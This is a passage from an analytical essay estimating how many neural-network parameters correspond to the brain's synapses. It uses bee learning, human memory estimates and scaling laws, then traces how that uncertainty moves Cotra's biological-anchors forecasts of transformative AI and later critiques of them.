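Insects allow a more controlled comparison because experimenters can give them nearly the same task as a network. A honeybee has about a million neurons and a billion synapses. In 2004 Zhang and colleagues trained bees to enter a maze, look at a sample picture, and fly to whichever of four pictures matched it for sugar water. After about 80 rewarded visits each, the bees had to choose a different picture of the same kind of thing as the sample, such as another star-shaped flower or another landscape. They chose correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, although their training had rewarded only exact matches. The pictures were far enough away that the bees probably saw them at only about 20 × 20 pixels.

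A 12-layer convolutional network that Lee and colleagues published in 2019 does a similar task. It sees one labelled example from each of five classes, then classifies a new 32 × 32 pixel image. It was right 72.8% of the time. The bees' score would correspond to roughly 55% with five options, so the network did better, though its classes may have been easier to tell apart.

The network has about 12 million parameters. The mushroom bodies, which are important for learning in bees, take up about a third of the bee brain, so they hold about 330 million synapses if synapses are spread evenly. That is about 27 synapses per parameter, or a k of about 0.04.

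The gap in computation is larger. Applying Carlsmith's method to the mushroom bodies gives about 4 × 10⁹ FLOP per second. If a bee takes five seconds to choose, which is a guess, it uses

4 × 10⁹ × 5 = 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP

while the network needs about 3 × 10⁷ FLOP per image, some 700 times less.

Both gaps overstate how many synapses the bee needs for the task, because it uses the same tissue for smells, landmarks and much else. Carlsmith guesses that recognising images takes only 0.3 to 10% of the human visual cortex. If the same share holds for the mushroom bodies, the bee uses 1 to 33 million synapses where the model uses 12 million parameters, and k is between 0.4 and 12. The bee comparison is therefore compatible with one parameter per synapse. In humans, the same correction to the visual cortex's 30 to 50 trillion synapses still leaves 90 billion to 5 trillion for recognising images, at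 least 900 times the number of parameters in a typical image classifier in 2022.

The network had already trained on tens of thousands of labelled images from other classes, whereas the bees had evolved abilities and whatever they had learned in a short life outdoors. Nobody knows how much of the bees' skill was innate.

### Hinton's argument

In an October 2023 interview with CBS News, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, estimated that the largest chatbots have about a trillion connections and the human brain about 100 trillion. Because the chatbots nevertheless know far more than a person, he suggested that they have a much better way of getting knowledge into their connections. Hamilton (2023), in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter*, reports that Hinton made a similar argument that May, saying that GPT-4 has 500 billion to a trillion connections and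 knows "hundreds of times more" than any one person.

Taken literally, Hinton's comparison gives GPT-4 a hundred times the knowledge of a brain in a hundredth of the connections, which is 10,000 times as much per connection. For factual knowledge, k would then be 0.0001 or less. Both figures are uncertain, because OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's size and Hinton gave no measurement of how much it knows.

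The psychologist Gary Marcus rejects the comparison altogether in *What was 60 Minutes thinking, in that interview with Geoff Hinton?* He objects that brain connections differ from those in chatbots, partly because it matters which of more than a thousand types of neuron they join. He also calls the knowledge in chatbots patchy. For example, a chatbot could name Tom Cruise's mother but fail to infer that Cruise was her son. That weakens the claim that a chatbot knows more in every sense, and knowing facts is different from being able to use them. But his examples come from the models of 2023, and even then a chatbot could answer questions in more subjects than any person could, so being unreliable doesn't mean that a model stores few facts.

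Another reply is that most of the brain does other work, such as seeing and moving. This is true but explains only part of the difference. If only a tenth of the cortex held factual knowledge, that tenth would have about 16 trillion synapses, and a chatbot with a hundred times a person's knowledge would still store 1,600 times as much per connection. To explain the rest, we have to look at how much people know and how much they have had the chance to learn.

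### How much do people remember?

*How Much Do People Remember?* (Landauer, 1986) estimates that an adult has about 10⁹ bits of learned information. Landauer's methods measured what people retain, so they didn't depend on how the brain stores it. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) describes the main method. Landauer collected experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures, or heard words, music or nonsense syllables, and took a test minutes to days later. The tests mostly used true-or-false or multiple-choice questions, which can detect even a vague memory. Comparing the scores with those of people who had never seen the material showed how many correct answers were good guesses.

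Landauer converted recognition into bits by imagining that memory stores a random code for each picture. With a code of b bits, a new picture has a 1 in 2^b chance of matching any particular stored one. Someone who has seen 10,000 pictures and rarely mistakes a new one for an old one therefore needs codes longer than log₂ 10,000, or about 13 bits. Landauer estimated 10 to 14 bits per item. He divided the information people retained by the time they had spent studying, and got close to 2 bits per second for every kind of material. Over a lifetime, that adds up to somewhat more than 10⁹ bits, or a few hundred megabytes.

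Merkle thinks Landauer's estimate is good to about a factor of ten. It leaves out motor skills, such as riding a bicycle, and a test can detect only the details it covers. It also measures what people have taken in, which may be much less than they could hold. Standing (1973) found in *Learning 10,000 Pictures* that the amount people remember grows as a power of the amount they see, a curve with no upper limit. When Lawrence Hunter criticised Landauer's method in 1988, Landauer titled his reply "An estimate of how much people remember, not of underlying cognitive capacities."

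In *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, Mollica and Piantadosi (2019) made a separate estimate for language. For each kind of knowledge, they asked how many possibilities a learner has to rule out.

| Knowledge | Best estimate, bits | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Word meanings | 12,000,000 | 40,000 words and idioms, 300 bits each |
| Word forms | 400,000 | 10 bits for each sequence of sounds |
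| Word frequencies | 80,000 | four levels, or 2 bits, per word |
| Speech sounds | 750 | 50 sounds, 15 bits each |
| Syntax | 697 | the correct structures of 111 textbook sentences |

The syntax row is based on the number of ways to group the words in a sentence. A three-word sentence has two possible groupings, so knowing the right one takes 1 bit. An 11-word sentence has 16,796, which takes 14 bits. The total across all rows is about 12.5 million bits, with a lower bound of 0.8 million and an upper bound of 41 million. To learn 12.5 million bits in 18 years, a child would have to learn about 1,900 bits a day.

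Nearly all of Mollica and Piantadosi's estimate depends on word meanings, which are also the hardest part to measure. They treat each meaning as a small region in a space with 300 dimensions. Learning a word narrows the spread of possibilities in each dimension from R to r, and they calculate the information gained as ½ log₂(R/r), or about 1 bit per dimension. If R and r are standard deviations, as they state, the correct formula is log₂(R/r), and their best estimate doubles to about 3 megabytes. They also leave out which words tend to follow each other, tone of voice, and how people use language in context.

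All these numbers are far smaller than the number of synapses. Landauer's 10⁹ bits is one bit for every 200,000 of the brain's 200 trillion synapses. The estimate for language is one bit for every 320,000 to 560,000 synapses in the language areas. Trained language models store facts at 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, 10⁹ bits would fit in 500 million parameters, and everything in the table would fit in about 6 million.

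A model with 6 million parameters can't hold an adult conversation. A model also needs parameters for using stored knowledge, and recall tests don't measure those. Landauer speculated that people can retrieve facts flexibly and creatively because the brain has far more hardware than it needs to store them. If he was right, the synapses that seem idle improve performance without storing separate facts.

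### Data per parameter

A person also has very little data for so many synapses. Two billion seconds is about 63 years, so a brain with 10¹⁴ synapses has

10¹⁴ ÷ (2 × 10⁹) = 50,000 synapses per second of life

At Landauer's 2 bits per second, each bit learned has 25,000 synapses available.

Reading gives a similar result. Millidge calculates that someone who read 250 words a minute nonstop for 80 years would read about 10¹⁰ words. At two hours a day, the total would be about 900 million. DeepMind's Chinchilla results imply that a language model makes the best use of its computing budget when trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. The table counts each word as one token, although the average is slightly more.

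| Learner | Parameters or synapses | Words or tokens | Data per parameter or synapse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person, reading constantly | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁰ | 0.0001 |
| PaLM (2022) | 540 billion | 780 billion | 1.4 |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| Llama 3.1 (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 |

By the Chinchilla rule, a model with 10¹⁴ parameters would need 2 × 10¹⁵ training tokens, 200,000 times what the constant reader gets. The constant reader's 10¹⁰ words would be the right amount for only 500 million parameters, which is also the size of model that could hold Landauer's 10⁹ bits. The agreement may be a coincidence, but both calculations give a number far below the synapse count.

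People learn from more than text. At the 60 frames per second Millidge assumed, a person would see 150 billion images in 80 years, not the 2.5 billion he gave, which is the number of seconds in that time. Most frames are nearly identical to the one before, though, so one image per second may be a fairer count. If each image is worth 256 tokens, a typical number for image models, 80 years of vision supplies about 6 × 10¹¹ tokens, enough for some 32 billion parameters. This estimate is very rough and applies a rule for text to images, but even a hundred times more data would not be enough for the 30 to 50 trillion synapses of the visual cortex. Labelled data are scarcer still. Zador points out that naming an object every second for a year would give a child only 3 × 10⁷ labelled examples.

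The best reply to Hinton is that chatbots train on far more text than a person can read. Llama 3.1 trained on over a thousand times as much text as someone reading constantly could get through, and more than 10,000 times as much as someone who reads for two hours a day. If chatbots with that much training hold hundreds of times more knowledge than a person, they have stored less per word than the person has. The brain may store little per synapse because it has received little to store, not because its learning algorithm is bad at packing in knowledge. Hinton's comparison can't distinguish between these explanations, since nobody has given a brain trillions of words to see how many facts it could hold.

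Hinton had made much the same point in his 2014 lecture slides, *How to do backpropagation in a brain*. He compares 10¹⁴ synapses with 10⁹ seconds of life and concludes that synapses are "much cheaper than training cases."

### What could a learner gain from surplus parameters?

If data are scarce and synapses are cheap, it can pay to have more synapses than the data could ever fill. DeepMind's fit to its Chinchilla experiments shows the effect for language models:

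loss = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and a lower loss means better predictions. D is 10¹⁰ throughout the table, which is about the number of tokens in a lifetime of constant reading.

| Parameters | Loss |
| --- | --- |
| 500 million | 2.79 |
| 10 billion | 2.50 |
| 1 trillion | 2.37 |
| 100 trillion | 2.35 |

Going from 500 million parameters to a trillion lowers the loss by 0.41. The smaller model would need about 37 times as much text to match the larger one, so a learner who can't get more text gains a lot from the extra parameters. Another hundredfold increase in parameters lowers the loss by almost nothing, because nearly all the error that learning could still remove comes from the shortage of data.

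The exact numbers mean little so far beyond the sizes tested, since DeepMind's models had at most 16 billion parameters. The formula also ignores overfitting, a serious risk for a network with far more parameters than examples. In his slides, Hinton proposes noise as the remedy. Random spikes make the network behave a little differently each time, like a large collection of networks that share the same synapses. Averaging their answers cancels some of their separate mistakes. The brain's unreliable synapses would then serve a purpose similar to dropout, as Bartol and colleagues suggested.

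Extra parameters may also help a network find a good solution faster. As with the networks that learned only their biases, a larger network is more likely to contain useful units by chance, so it has less to learn from examples. Children's brains form excess synapses and later prune them, which fits this idea but doesn't prove that the excess synapses make children learn quickly.

Millidge preferred a different explanation, that the brain learns more from each example than current models do. People can seek out the experiences they need, whereas a model is trained on whatever text comes next. Brains have also been under strong evolutionary pressure to learn efficiently. He noted that animals with larger brains have larger visual cortices, even though they probably see about as much as animals with smaller brains. This would be odd if extra synapses were useless without extra data. The observation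 supports the idea that surplus synapses are useful just as well, and the two explanations are compatible.

If surplus synapses help in this way, k by performance depends on how much data the artificial model gets. A model might need very many parameters to learn as well as a person does from one person's experience, but it can reach the same performance with far fewer if it is trained on trillions of words.

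## How far does each choice move the implied parameter count?

The number of parameters per synapse, k, moves the implied parameter count more than any other choice. k varies by a factor of about 2 if it is based on comparing counts, 40 if it is based on information and 12,000 if it is based on performance. The number of synapses is uncertain by a factor of about three, and including storage outside synapses hardly changes the parameter count. A tenfold change in that count moves a forecast like Cotra's by roughly one to four years, much less than her mistake about algorithmic progress did.

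### One choice at a time

The earlier formula, P = k × S, needs two more terms:

P = S × u × k + X

S is the number of synapses, u is the share of synapses with separately learned strengths, and X is the number of learned values stored outside synapses. Under the simple assumption, S is 10¹⁴, u and k are 1, and X is 0, which gives 10¹⁴ parameters. The table changes one of these values at a time.

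| Choice | Low | High | Implied parameters | Shift in orders of magnitude | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Synapses, S | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ | 4 × 10¹⁴ | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ to 4 × 10¹⁴ | +0.1 to +0.6 | Measured in small samples, then extrapolated |
| Share learned separately, u | 0.18 | 1 | 1.8 × 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ | −0.7 to 0 | Measured in LeNet-5, assumed for brains |
| k by count | 1 | 2.24 | 10¹⁴ to 2.2 × 10¹⁴ | 0 to +0.35 | Assumed |
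| k by information | 0.03 | 1.2 | 3 × 10¹² to 1.2 × 10¹⁴ | −1.5 to +0.1 | Measured for parameters, theoretical for synapses |
| k by performance | 0.001 | 12 | 10¹¹ to 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | −3 to +1.1 | Known model sizes, assumed shares of brain tissue |
| Storage outside synapses, X | 0 | 4.3 × 10¹¹ | 10¹⁴ to 1.004 × 10¹⁴ | 0 to +0.002 | Assumed |

The low synapse count is the bottom of the confidence interval for the neocortex alone, and the high count is twice the best estimate for the whole brain. Published forecasts differ far more than the measurements do. Millidge's lower figure of 10 trillion (10¹³) is two orders of magnitude below the often-quoted 10¹⁵, while the measurements leave an uncertainty of only about half an order of magnitude.

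A u of 0.18 for the whole brain is probably too low, because sharing weights helps mainly with vision. If it applied only to the visual cortex, about 30% of the cortex, u would be

0.7 + 0.3 × 0.18 ≈ 0.75

and the parameter count would fall by only 0.1 orders of magnitude. Synapses whose strengths come from chance or genetic rules would lower u further, but nobody has measured how many there are.

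The high value of k by count is 2.24, the sum of one number for each synapse's strength, one for how much transmitter it releases, and 0.24 for dendrites that learning can adjust. For k by performance, the low value comes from comparing image classifiers with the part of the human visual cortex that might recognise images, and the high value comes from the bee comparison.

X allows five learned numbers per neuron. If the molecules in every neuron stored a million learned bits, they would add about 2.4 × 10¹⁶ parameters at 3.6 bits per parameter, but no experiment has found storage near that scale.

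### Combining the choices

The three versions of k are alternatives, so each calculation can use only one of them. The widest possible range comes from setting every input to its low value and then every input to its high value. For information, this gives

1.3 × 10¹⁴ × 0.18 × 0.03 ≈ 7 × 10¹¹

4 × 10¹⁴ × 1 × 1.2 ≈ 4.8 × 10¹⁴

The two results differ by a factor of almost 700. But each requires every input to be extreme in the same direction, which is unlikely if the inputs are independent.

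Independent errors partly cancel. On a logarithmic scale, their variances add:

total spread = √(s₁² + s₂² + …)

Each s is half the width of one input's range, in orders of magnitude. Four inputs with a spread of half an order each have a total spread of √(4 × 0.25), or one order, whereas multiplying the extremes would give two orders in each direction. For information, the three spreads are 0.24, 0.37 and 0.80:

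√(0.06 + 0.14 + 0.64) ≈ 0.92

The midpoints of the three ranges multiply to 1.8 × 10¹³ parameters, and the likelier range extends 0.92 orders of magnitude to either side.

| Sense of k | All extremes | Variances added | Midpoint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Count | 2.3 × 10¹³ to 9 × 10¹⁴ | 4.8 × 10¹³ to 4.4 × 10¹⁴ | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ |
| Information | 7 × 10¹¹ to 4.8 × 10¹⁴ | 2.2 × 10¹² to 1.5 × 10¹⁴ | 1.8 × 10¹³ |
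| Performance | 1.3 × 10¹¹ to 4.8 × 10¹⁵ | 2.2 × 10¹¹ to 2.8 × 10¹⁵ | 2.5 × 10¹³ |

(The performance row sets u to 1, because k by performance already includes the effect of weight sharing.)

The simple assumption's 10¹⁴ parameters fall within all three of the likelier ranges, though near the top of the information range. This is weak support, since the performance range covers four orders of magnitude and would include almost any guess. The midpoints aren't best estimates, because they depend on the ranges' endpoints, which come from unrelated studies that didn't assign probabilities to them.

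Adding variances narrows the range for performance very little, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from k. The same is true to a lesser degree for information. An exact count of the brain's synapses would reduce the spread for information only from 0.92 to 0.88.

### Inputs that overlap

The square-root formula assumes that the inputs are independent. If two of them are correlated, the total becomes

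√(s₁² + s₂² + 2ρs₁s₂)

where ρ is the correlation between them. Two spreads of half an order combine to 0.71 if ρ is 0, to 1 if ρ is 1, and to nothing if ρ is −1.

At least two of the correlations here are negative. Barrett and van Rossum calculated that, in neurons with many synapses, the capacity per synapse falls as synapses are added, so a high synapse count goes with a low k when k is measured by information. Dendrites could add 0.24 learned numbers per synapse if each neuron has 10,000 synapses, but only 0.12 if it has 20,000.

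Other combinations count the same thing twice:

- Weight sharing is part of both u and k by performance.
- The 2.3 bits behind the high k by information already cover some choices of dendritic branch.
- Two-valued strengths and spontaneous change give two estimates of the same k, not two factors to multiply.
- Phi-3-mini matched PaLM on one exam with under a hundredth of the parameters, partly because training methods had improved. A forecast that lowers k for this reason and then also adds algorithmic progress from 2020 onwards credits the same improvement twice.

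The last problem is easy to miss because the two numbers enter a forecast at different stages. Cotra's training requirement is for 2020 algorithms, so a k taken from newer models must be corrected before it is used there.

### From parameters to training compute

In Cotra's formula, training compute is F × H × K × P^α, where F is the computation the model performs per subjective second and P is its parameter count. If F stays fixed, cutting the parameter count tenfold reduces training compute by a factor of 10^α, which is 6.3 with the α of 0.8 from her example and 10 with the α of 1 that the Chinchilla results suggest. If F also falls tenfold, training compute falls by a factor of 63 or 100. Cotra likewise says that one order of magnitude in the model's computation becomes about two in training.

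Which case applies depends on the reason for the change. Weight sharing lowers the number of parameters but leaves the computation almost unchanged, as does a lower k based on information, provided the forecaster keeps the same estimate of the brain's speed. A lower synapse count, S, affects both, because estimates of brain computation often start from that count. An error in S can therefore matter more than an equally large error in k. Complex dendrites can raise F while leaving P nearly the same, in which case a tenfold increase in F means ten times more training compute.

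With Cotra's central F of 10¹⁶, her short horizon of 32 seconds and the constants from her example, the more likely range for information gives a training requirement of about 4 × 10³⁰ to 1.2 × 10³² FLOP, a spread of about 30 times. Using her medium horizon of nine hours multiplies either figure by about 1,000, so the choice of horizon matters more than this whole range of k.

Cotra also assumed about three orders of magnitude of uncertainty on either side when she estimated how much larger or smaller than the brain a transformative model would be. Adding the spread of 0.92 to that gives

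√(3² + 0.92²) ≈ 3.1

Even an exact answer for k by information would therefore leave her estimate of the model's size almost as uncertain as before.

### From compute to dates

Effective compute is the computation available for training multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it. If it grows g-fold every year, growing by one order of magnitude takes 1 ÷ log₁₀ g years. Scott Alexander's 2026 review on Astral Codex Ten reports 10.7-fold annual growth, compared with the 3.6-fold growth expected by Cotra and by Tom Davidson, who published an updated version of her model in 2023. An order of magnitude therefore takes about 1.0 year at the faster rate and 1.8 years at the slower one.

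| Tenfold reduction in | α | Training compute falls by | Years earlier at 10.7× | Years earlier at 3.6× |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parameters only | 0.8 | 6.3 times | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Parameters only | 1 | 10 times | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Parameters and runtime compute | 0.8 | 63 times | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| Parameters and runtime compute | 1 | 100 times | 1.9 | 3.6 |

If α is 1 and runtime compute is fixed, the more likely range for information is 1.8 years wide at the faster rate and 3.3 years wide at the slower rate. For performance, the range is 4.0 years wide at the faster rate and 7.4 at the slower.

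The slower rate, 3.6 times a year, may still be too high. Alexander describes the whole gap that AI had to cross as about twelve orders of magnitude. If effective compute grew 3.6 times a year from 2020, it would cross that gap in 22 years, by 2042. But Astral Codex Ten's original article on Cotra's forecast gives the median as 2052, and twelve orders of magnitude in 32 years is an average of only 2.4 times a year. Either Cotra expected growth to slow down, or 3.6 is higher than the rate she expected. (The review also gives 3.6 as the actual growth in computation without better algorithms, so one of the two figures could be a mistake.) At 2.4 times a year, one order of magnitude takes 2.7 years.

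The conversion also assumes that growth continues at a steady rate. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that current trends in computing, investment, data, hardware and energy can continue until 2030. It says the most credible reasons for a change include investor sentiment, tight regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and AI taking over much of AI research, which could speed growth up. If growth slows after 2030, each order of magnitude will take longer, so the same error in the parameter count will correspond to more years.

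### Why the forecast was late

At a growth rate of 10.7 times a year, AI would grow by the same twelve orders of magnitude in about 12 years, by 2032. The choice of growth rate therefore moves the date by ten years, several times more than a tenfold change in parameters does.

Alexander attributes most of the error to Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress. Cotra relied mainly on a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained six image classifiers dating from 2012 to 2019 until each matched AlexNet, the leading model of 2012. The computation needed fell 44-fold over that period, halving about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for a transformative model, because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a task that no model can do yet. Alexander argues that the study instead understated the progress to expect. Later research found that measured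 progress differs by a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks, and matching AlexNet was an easy one.

Her adjustment explains only part of the gap. Without it, her estimate would have been a halving every 16 months, or an improvement of about 68% a year, which is still far below the 200% that Alexander reports. She warned readers that she spent less time on this input than on the other main parts of her model.

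The error was so large because it compounds. If algorithms improve threefold a year instead of 1.3-fold, the gap grows by a factor of 2.3 every year, reaching about 4,300 after ten years. An error in k changes the requirement by the same factor however many years pass.

Other reviewers criticised how Cotra's model handled uncertainty. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, whom Alexander quotes, thought it was overconfident because it used single values instead of probability distributions for inputs such as the rate of algorithmic progress. Epoch AI objected instead that the model's many free variables make its range of training requirements very broad. Both criticisms seem right, because Cotra gave wide distributions to the AI system's size and the horizon length, but not to the growth rates used to convert a training requirement into a date.

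Another objection is to the tenfold allowance for artificial architectures, which raises both F and P. *Open Thread 422* on Alexander's blog relays it from a reader, David Schneider-Joseph. Cotra compared human technology with nature, using examples such as dialysis machines and kidneys, or solar panels and leaves. He argues that most of these comparisons have little to do with the algorithms of 2020 and would have suggested much the same allowance 20 years earlier or later. He puts her estimate at about 2.5 orders of magnitude. Her neural network hypotheses use one, but the objection applies to either figure. With an α of 0.8, dropping the tenfold allowance would bring the date forward by 1.7 to 3.2 years, the same effect as a tenfold cut in the synapse count.

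Fixing the parameter count also means that the Chinchilla results delay capable AI in Cotra's model, as nostalgebraist (2022), in *[Link] Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, described. Those results showed how to get better performance from the same amount of compute, which should bring capable AI closer. But the model still requires a network that uses about as much compute to run as a brain, and that network now needs more training data. The formula does not lower P when smaller networks become more capable. The delay is limited, though, because Cotra's distribution for α already gave substantial weight to values of 1 or more.

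Later forecasts kept the assumptions about brain size, but the forecast date moved by more than two decades. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Davidson's model and Epoch AI's GATE determine the training requirement for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI about as capable as people, in the same way as Cotra did. They add the effect of AI speeding up AI research. Alexander says that this moved the median from 2053 to 2043, and that when John Crox recalculated Davidson's model with newer figures in 2025, it gave 2030.

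### Bounds instead of dates

Cotra's defenders say that her method was never meant to predict a particular year. *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* argues that most of Eliezer Yudkowsky's criticism targets assumptions about how AI will develop that her report explicitly doesn't make. Holden Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, accepts many of the method's weaknesses. The method assumes that computing power is the only major obstacle to transformative AI and that trial and error on a huge scale is the route to it, and he thinks both assumptions are probably wrong. Unlike a climate model, which tries to include every major influence on temperature, the method leaves out factors that are almost certain to matter.

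He still finds it useful for deciding which probabilities a reasonable person could defend.

| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he considers defensible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | about 67% | 33% to 90% |

His argument for 2060 is that developers could by then afford even enormous training runs, including runs for models ten times the size of a brain. By 2100, they could afford as much computation as all animal brains in history have performed. If nobody had built transformative AI by those dates, a shortage of computing power would probably not be the reason.

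This is a good defence of the later dates for almost any k. With runtime compute fixed and α at 1, going from the bottom of the performance range to the top shifts the date by about seven years at the slower growth rate, a small part of the 40 years between Karnofsky's article and 2060.

The defence is weaker for 2036. Karnofsky had little sympathy for anyone who put the probability above 50%, partly because computing power might still be too scarce for tasks with long horizons. That judgment depends on the growth rate that turned out to be wrong. Over the 15 years he had in mind, effective compute would grow by about 15 orders of magnitude at 10.7 times a year, compared with about 8 at 3.6 times a year.
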